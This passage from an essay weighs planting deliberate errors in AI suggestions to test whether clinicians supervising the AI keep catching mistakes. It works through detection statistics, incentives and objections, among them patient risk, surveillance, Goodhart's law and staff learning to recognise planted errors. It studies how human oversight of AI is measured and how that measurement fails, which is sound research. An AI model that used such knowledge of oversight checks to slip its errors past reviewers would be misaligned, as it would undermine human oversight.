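Mitchell and colleagues propose the same thing for people who supervise AI agents. Their "canaries" are errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If she misses one, the organisation could give her a break, move her to another task or retrain her.

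The proposal would give the hospital a set of suggestions that it knows to be wrong, which its logs lack. It could plant one a day from the first week and see whether staff catch a smaller share over time.

One clinician's results would be too imprecise to judge her by. If she caught 12 of the 20 errors planted in a month, her detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. A hospital with 50 clinicians would have 1,000 planted errors in the same month, enough to estimate the group's average detection rate to within about three percentage points. Differences between clinicians would make that margin slightly wider. The hospital could then detect a ten-point decline and compare the effects of different prompts.

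Planted errors might also slow the decline. They counter learned distrust by making checking more worthwhile, and gaming by making careless answers riskier. Suppose the hospital adds one planted error to the clinician's 40 daily cases, and she would give up five minutes to avoid the awkward conversation that follows if she misses it. Each careless confirmation then has a one in 41 chance of leading to that conversation, equivalent to an average loss of about 7 seconds. If confirming without thinking saves her 19 seconds, this offsets more than a third of the saving, and no colleague has to read her reasons.

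Researchers already use planted errors to measure overreliance, as in the meal experiment and Anthropic's test of approval prompts. Nobody seems to have tested whether regularly finding planted errors keeps people alert over weeks of real work with AI advice.

### Objections to planting errors

Staff time is the smallest drawback of planted errors. If each takes two minutes to check and explain, one a day for each of 50 clinicians uses 100 minutes of staff time a day. The danger to patients is more serious, because a clinician who misses a planted error has confirmed the wrong treatment, whereas an officer who misses a projected gun has only let an ordinary bag through. The software would have to cancel every such order before it reached the pharmacy, and if it failed, a patient could receive the wrong treatment. A hospital could avoid this by planting errors in practice cases, but clinicians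 would soon know which cases were practice.

Clinicians may also lose trust in the AI, or in the hospital. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, one planted error a day makes little difference to how reliable it seems. If it is wrong in one case out of 1,000, a clinician would see a real error about every 25 working days and a planted one every day, or 26 times as many errors as the AI makes. She might then start rejecting good suggestions. Telling her straight away which errors were planted would help her judge the AI fairly, but she might also learn that nearly every error she finds is a test.

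Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are judged by it. A clinician can catch every planted error by rejecting every suggestion, so the hospital would also have to count the good suggestions she rejects. It would get more reliable data if it used the results to evaluate the prompt rather than the clinician.

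The hardest objection to answer is that people learn to spot planted errors. If the hospital always plants tenfold overdoses, clinicians will learn to look for tenfold overdoses. They would keep catching the planted errors while missing more of the real ones, and the hospital would conclude that its forcing step still worked. Errors that the AI has made in the past would be harder to recognise as planted than invented ones, especially if the hospital changed them regularly.

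A hospital could also check for this by having independent reviewers go through a sample of charts every few months, count the unplanted wrong suggestions that clinicians had confirmed, and compare the result with the score on planted ones. An airport can't do the same because bombs are much rarer than wrong treatment suggestions.
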